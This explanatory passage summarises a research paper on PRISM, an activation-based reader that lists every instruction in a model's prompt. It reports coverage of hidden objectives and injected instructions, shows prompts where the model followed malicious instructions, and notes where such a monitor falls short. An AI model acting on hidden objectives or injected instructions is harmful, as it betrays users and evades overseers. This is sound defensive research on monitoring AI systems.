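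Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, argue that readers trained to answer questions, predict concepts or rebuild activations can drop or merge individual instructions. PRISM instead learns to list every instruction in a model's prompt. It reads activations from the last 128 tokens of the model's response and never sees the prompt. After training on example lists, it goes through reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. The main part of the reward is

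coverage − 0.4 × hallucination

*Coverage* is the share of the prompt's instructions that the list includes, and *hallucination* is the share of listed items without support. A further penalty applies to lists that are much too long or short, because a reader could otherwise pad its list or merge many instructions into one item.

The table shows coverage on 1,000 test prompts. GPT-5.5 read the response as text, while the other readers used activations from Qwen3.5-9B.

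| Reader | Ordinary requests | Role and style constraints | Hidden objectives | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text only | 92% | 44% | 46% | 54% |
| LatentQA | 77% | 31% | 37% | 33% |
| Activation Oracles | 90% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| PRISM before reinforcement learning | 97% | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| PRISM | 98% | 76% | 65% | 69% |

The two earlier activation readers, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, did worse than the text reader in every column. They often summarized only a prompt's one or two main instructions, which left little room for false claims but omitted the rest. PRISM's hallucination rate was 2%, but the judge counted an item as supported if it fitted the prompt or the response, even if the activations contained no trace of it.

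A method can have high average coverage because it lists the harmless instructions, yet miss the malicious one, which matters most for security. Among malicious instructions alone, PRISM found 84% of the hidden objectives and 68% of the injected instructions, compared with 56% and 54% for GPT-5.5. Gressel and colleagues selected prompts where the model followed the malicious instruction, so the response itself could contain clues.

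To see how much of PRISM's coverage came from the response alone, the researchers ran the same response through the model again while preventing its tokens from attending to the prompt. Average coverage fell from 77% to 54%, and coverage of hidden objectives fell from 65% to 33%. Much of what PRISM reports is therefore available from the wording of the response, but its reports of hidden objectives depend more on information carried over from the prompt.

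PRISM can also list instructions that the model refused to follow. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts from a public collection, yet PRISM recovered 62% of the malicious instructions. A monitor would therefore need other evidence to tell whether the model was acting on a listed instruction.
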